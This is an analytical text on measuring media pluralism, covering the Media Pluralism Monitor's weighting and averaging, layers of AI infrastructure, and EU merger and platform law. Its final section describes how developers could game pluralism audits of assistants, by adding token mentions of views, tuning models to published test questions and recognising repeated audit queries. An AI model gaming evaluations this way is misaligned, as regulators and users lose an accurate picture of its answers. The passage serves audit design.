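In 2025 the Monitor added a question about whether AI companies pay publishers for using their work. A country is low risk if it has many significant agreements, medium risk if it has only a few or if only the main outlets have them, and high risk if it has none. Another question covers whether the terms are public. Blagojev and colleagues report that 24 of the 27 EU countries had no negotiations or only very limited ones. The significant agreements were in Germany, France and Spain. They involved mainstream media, and their financial and legal details were private.

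The 2026 edition added a question about collective licensing, in which publishers negotiate together so that small outlets can also be paid. Denmark's publishers have an organisation for this purpose, which moved from mediation to legal action in 2025 to seek payment for journalism used in AI systems.

These questions concern whether journalism can support itself, not what assistants tell their users. That matters for pluralism because assistants depend on other people's reporting. But if all of a country's publishers signed agreements and its assistants then cited only those publishers, the risk score could fall while the range of sources narrowed.

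The Monitor's audience figure for online news leaves out intermediaries. A second figure covers the whole online audience, but the questionnaire lists search engines, social media and news aggregators as examples, not assistants. A reader who switches from a newspaper's website to ChatGPT would disappear from the first figure and might not appear in the second.

### Judgement, weights and averages

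The scores depend heavily on the judgement of a few researchers in each country. For example, they decide whether violations of activists' freedom of expression are "occasional" or "systematic", and answering "systematic" doubles the score for that question. The Centre's staff check every answer against its sources and against other countries. A group of national experts reviews the most sensitive answers, and for some countries an outside academic reviews all of them. These checks should catch careless or partisan answers, but they can't settle where "occasional" violations become "systematic".

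Scoring missing data also requires a judgement. If a country has neither revenue nor audience figures for a media sector, the Monitor treats this as very high risk, on the grounds that nobody can limit concentration without measuring it. This is a sensible warning, but the score then doesn't show whether the market is concentrated or the figures are just unavailable. The problem would be worse for assistants, because most data on their use are in the companies' own records.

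Equal weighting is harder to justify. Each of the twenty indicators makes up 5% of the country score, so media literacy counts as much as concentration among media companies. If the concentration indicator rose from its minimum of 3% to its maximum of 97%, the country score would rise by less than five points. Defenders can reply that nobody has agreed on better weights, and that the Monitor uses unequal ones where it has a clear basis, as with media sectors. But equal weighting is still a choice, and splitting a topic into two indicators doubles its weight.

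Averages can also hide a severe failing. Denmark's average risk score is 34%, but its media market scores 62%. The table shows a more extreme case, with three invented indicators for two countries.

| Indicator | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Threats to journalists | 50% | 10% |
| Concentration of ownership | 50% | 10% |
| Political control of public broadcasting | 50% | 90% |
| Average | 50% | 37% |
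| Worst score | 50% | 90% |

Country B is safer on average, but its worst score is worse than country A's. B's citizens may benefit little from safe journalists and varied media owners if most people there watch a government-controlled public broadcaster.

There are also measures between the two. For *n* indicators with scores xᵢ, a power mean is

M(p) = [(Σ xᵢ^p) / n]^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p grows, high scores count for more, and the result approaches the worst score. Country A gets 50% at every p, while Country B gets 37% when p is 1 and 53% when p is 2, so even a moderate emphasis on severe failings reverses the ranking. p plays the same role as the order q in Hill numbers, and an analyst can misuse it in the same way.

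If only the worst score counted, one wrong answer could determine a country's result, and a country with a single failing would rank no better than one that failed at everything. Europe would also look almost uniform, because most EU countries are at very high risk on concentration. The Monitor's practice of publishing area and indicator scores alongside the total is a better remedy, because readers who see Denmark's 34% can also see the 62%.

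The Finnish media scholar Kari Karppinen has argued that indicators make political choices look neutral. In the invented country, for example, a decision about cut-offs moved the score by 19 points, and a reader who saw only the result would take it for a fact about the country's media. Dragomir credits Karppinen with pushing researchers to go beyond counting outlets and ask who holds power in a media system.

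The Centre can answer that it does not hide its choices. Blagojev and colleagues describe the Monitor's approach as normative, publish the method, and put more emphasis in 2025 on describing each risk than on comparing scores. This answers the charge of concealment, but the scores reach more people than the explanations do. Lusa's headline in 2026 was that Portugal had stayed in 13th place. According to the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom's *MPM 2025 results* (2025), the Centre had changed or added 40 of the 200 questions the year before, so those results were not strictly comparable with earlier ones, and a country's rank can change because the questions changed.

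The political choices would remain even without scores. Ofcom, which refused to set a threshold for plurality, still has to decide how much each piece of evidence matters. A published formula lets critics change a weight or a cut-off and see whether the conclusion still holds.

### Extending the approach to AI

A national index of outlets assumes that people in a country choose from much the same supply of news. In *Safeguarding media pluralism in the online environment*, a study for the Council of Europe, Brogi and Albanesi (2026) argue that generative AI undermines this assumption by giving each person, as an "audience of one", a different stream of information. They conclude that the definition of media pluralism needs to be reconsidered.

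Dragomir keeps the existing data on ownership, funding and audiences and adds data on five layers of AI infrastructure. The last column of the table gives examples for the high street.

| Layer | What it consists of | A question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Text and other material from which models learn | Does it include the local papers? |
| Models | The trained systems | How many assistants run on the same one? |
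| Compute | Chips and cloud computers | Who could cut off an assistant's service? |
| Interfaces | Apps, search pages and voice assistants | Can users see where an answer came from? |
| Alignment | Training and rules that steer a model's behaviour | Does a rule stop it from recommending closure? |

A share register would not show many of these connections. Dragomir's example is the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, which the companies revised in April 2026, changing how much they depend on each other. Microsoft remains OpenAI's main cloud partner and can use its models until 2032, but OpenAI may now offer its products through other cloud companies.

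Dragomir also sorts the evidence by how easily a regulator can obtain it.

- *Observable now:* interfaces, the sources that answers cite, which publishers have licences, which block crawlers, and how much traffic publishers lose.
- *Partly observable:* ownership, partnerships, public contracts, and dependence on particular models or cloud companies.
- *Mostly hidden:* full training data, internal alignment processes and confidential agreements.

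The advice is to act on what is observable now and to build disclosure rules for the rest. But training data and alignment, two of the layers with the most direct effect on pluralism, are mostly hidden. A score based only on observable evidence would describe citations and licences well but could miss a rule that removes a view from every answer.

An auditor can detect narrow answers without seeing the hidden layers, for example by testing a model and finding that it never suggests charging drivers. But the test alone can't show whether the developer's rules, the training data or the search engine caused the omission. A regulator would need to know the cause before ordering a company to correct it.

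Averaging the five layers into one score would repeat the Monitor's problem. If every assistant depended on a single cloud company but gave a full range of views, the compute layer would be at high risk. A regulator who saw only the average of this and the low risks elsewhere could not tell that the dependence was dangerous or that the answers were broad.

The AI Pluralism Index, which Rashid Mushkani proposed in 2025, uses "pluralism" in a different sense. It scores how AI producers are governed, including how transparent and accountable they are and whether the people their systems affect can take part in decisions. It also treats missing evidence differently from the Monitor, reporting one score that gives no credit for unknown practices and another that leaves them out, so readers can see how much the missing evidence affects the result. If a company follows four of ten recommended practices,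 fails to follow one, and discloses nothing about the other five, it gets 40% on the first score and 80% on the second.

This index does not directly measure the range of views in an assistant's answers. A company could consult thousands of people and still train an assistant that always recommends closing the high street, while a secretive rival's assistant gives all four positions. Consultation might lead to broader answers, because people can complain about missing views. Researchers could check this by comparing companies' governance scores with the Overton coverage of their assistants.

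### Where the law could use a measure

Article 22 of the European Media Freedom Act, an EU law adopted in 2024, requires member states to assess how media mergers affect pluralism and editorial independence. The requirement has applied since August 2025, but the Centre reports that only four countries had rules for a separate assessment of this kind that year. Sixteen judged media mergers by economic criteria alone. By June 2026 the European Commission had not issued its guidelines for the assessment.

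A country's score in the Monitor would be too coarse for this purpose. Suppose a merger in the invented country raised the top four brands' share of the online audience from 38% to 61% and changed nothing else. The indicator for media providers would rise from 53% to 77%, but the country score by only about one point. An authority would need to measure the affected market before and after the merger. The Monitor is more useful as background, for example to show whether a country's regulator is independent.

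The first cases depended as much on jurisdiction as on measurement. In April 2026 the European Board for Media Services, which brings together national regulators, gave its first opinion on a merger, objecting to the sale of the Swiss publisher Ringier's Hungarian business to Indamedia, which observers consider close to the government. The Board looked at market shares, audiences, and the wider pattern of ownership in Hungary, and noted that no national authority had assessed the effect on pluralism. In Belgium, the publisher Rossel's purchase of IPM would bring all the French-language printed dailies under its sole or joint control. The Board expressed concern about a near-monopoly but declined to give a formal opinion because it considered the case "essentially national in nature". The Belgian competition authority approved the merger with conditions.

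Such a case could involve an assistant if an AI company tried to buy a newspaper group. The authority could compare the views in the newspapers with those in the assistant's answers and ask which views would disappear if one company controlled both. But answers can also narrow without a merger, such as when a developer licenses a rival's model for its assistant or retrains its own model.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is better suited to such changes because it does not depend on a merger. Every year, very large platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated) must assess the risks their services pose, including negative effects on media freedom and pluralism. They must also do this before introducing features likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

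The law doesn't treat assistants as a separate category. It covers AI Overviews as part of Google Search, a designated search engine. A stand-alone assistant has the same duties only if the Commission designates it as a platform or search engine. ChatGPT is probably large enough to be designated, since OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of its search feature in 2025. However, many requests to an assistant don't involve a search, so a designation that covered only search could leave out answers that the model writes from its training.

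The act also doesn't prescribe a way to measure pluralism, so each company can choose a measure that suits it. Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms* reports that the Commission and national regulators published their first overview of recurring risks, drawing on data from the platforms. They found serious risks but thought the companies generally managed them effectively. For assistants, regulators could ask every company to report the same figures before and after each major update, such as how many views a single answer covers and how many appear across a hundred answers. Independent auditors could then repeat the measurements.

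### When a score has consequences

Once a score can lead to a fine or block a merger, people have a reason to improve the score without improving what it measures. This can happen with laws as well as with AI. The Centre notes that new national laws on media mergers mostly repeat the wording of Article 22 without explaining how to apply it. Suppose the invented country copied the article into its law, and the Monitor's researchers accepted this as low risk. The country's indicator would fall from 53% to 50%, moving from medium-high to medium-low risk, even if no official knew how to carry out the assessment.

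Developers could raise an assistant's coverage by adding token mentions of other views. If any mention counts, an answer that argues for closing the high street can go from 25% to 100% coverage by adding a 20-word sentence on each of the other three positions. Auditors can make this harder by requiring a reason for each view, but developers can train a model to attach a stock reason to each one. Ratings from people who hold each view are harder to inflate this way.

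If a regulator withholds some of its test questions, an auditor can check whether a developer has tuned its model to the published ones by comparing them with unpublished ones of similar difficulty. Suppose there are 50 of each, and coverage has a standard deviation of 0.3 between questions. The standard error of the difference is then

√(0.3²/50 + 0.3²/50) = 0.06

If the assistant covers 90% of views on the published questions and 50% on the others, the 40-point gap is far too large to be due to chance. A 10-point gap could easily be due to chance, so the auditor would miss moderate tuning with a sample of this size. With 400 questions of each kind, the standard error would fall to about 2 percentage points, and the auditor could detect a 10-point gap.

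Unpublished questions don't stay secret for long, because the company receives them when the auditor asks them. Sending the same question a hundred times from one account also makes the test easy to recognise. Spreading the questions across ordinary accounts and replacing them after each audit would both help. But new questions make it harder to compare one year with the next, just as the Monitor's revisions do. The auditor could use the same rules each year to draw questions at random from a large pool, so that the sets differ but are equally difficult on average.

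A company can also cheat on a composite score by improving whichever component is easiest to improve. Suppose it scores 50% for risk on transparency, on the concentration of its citations and on missing viewpoints. If it publishes a detailed report that lowers its transparency risk to 5%, its average falls to 35%, even though its assistant's answers haven't changed. Using the worst score instead of the average would prevent this, but the company would then get no credit for improving anything else until it had fixed its worst result. A regulator could instead set a separate minimum for the coverage of viewpoints, which greater transparency could not offset.
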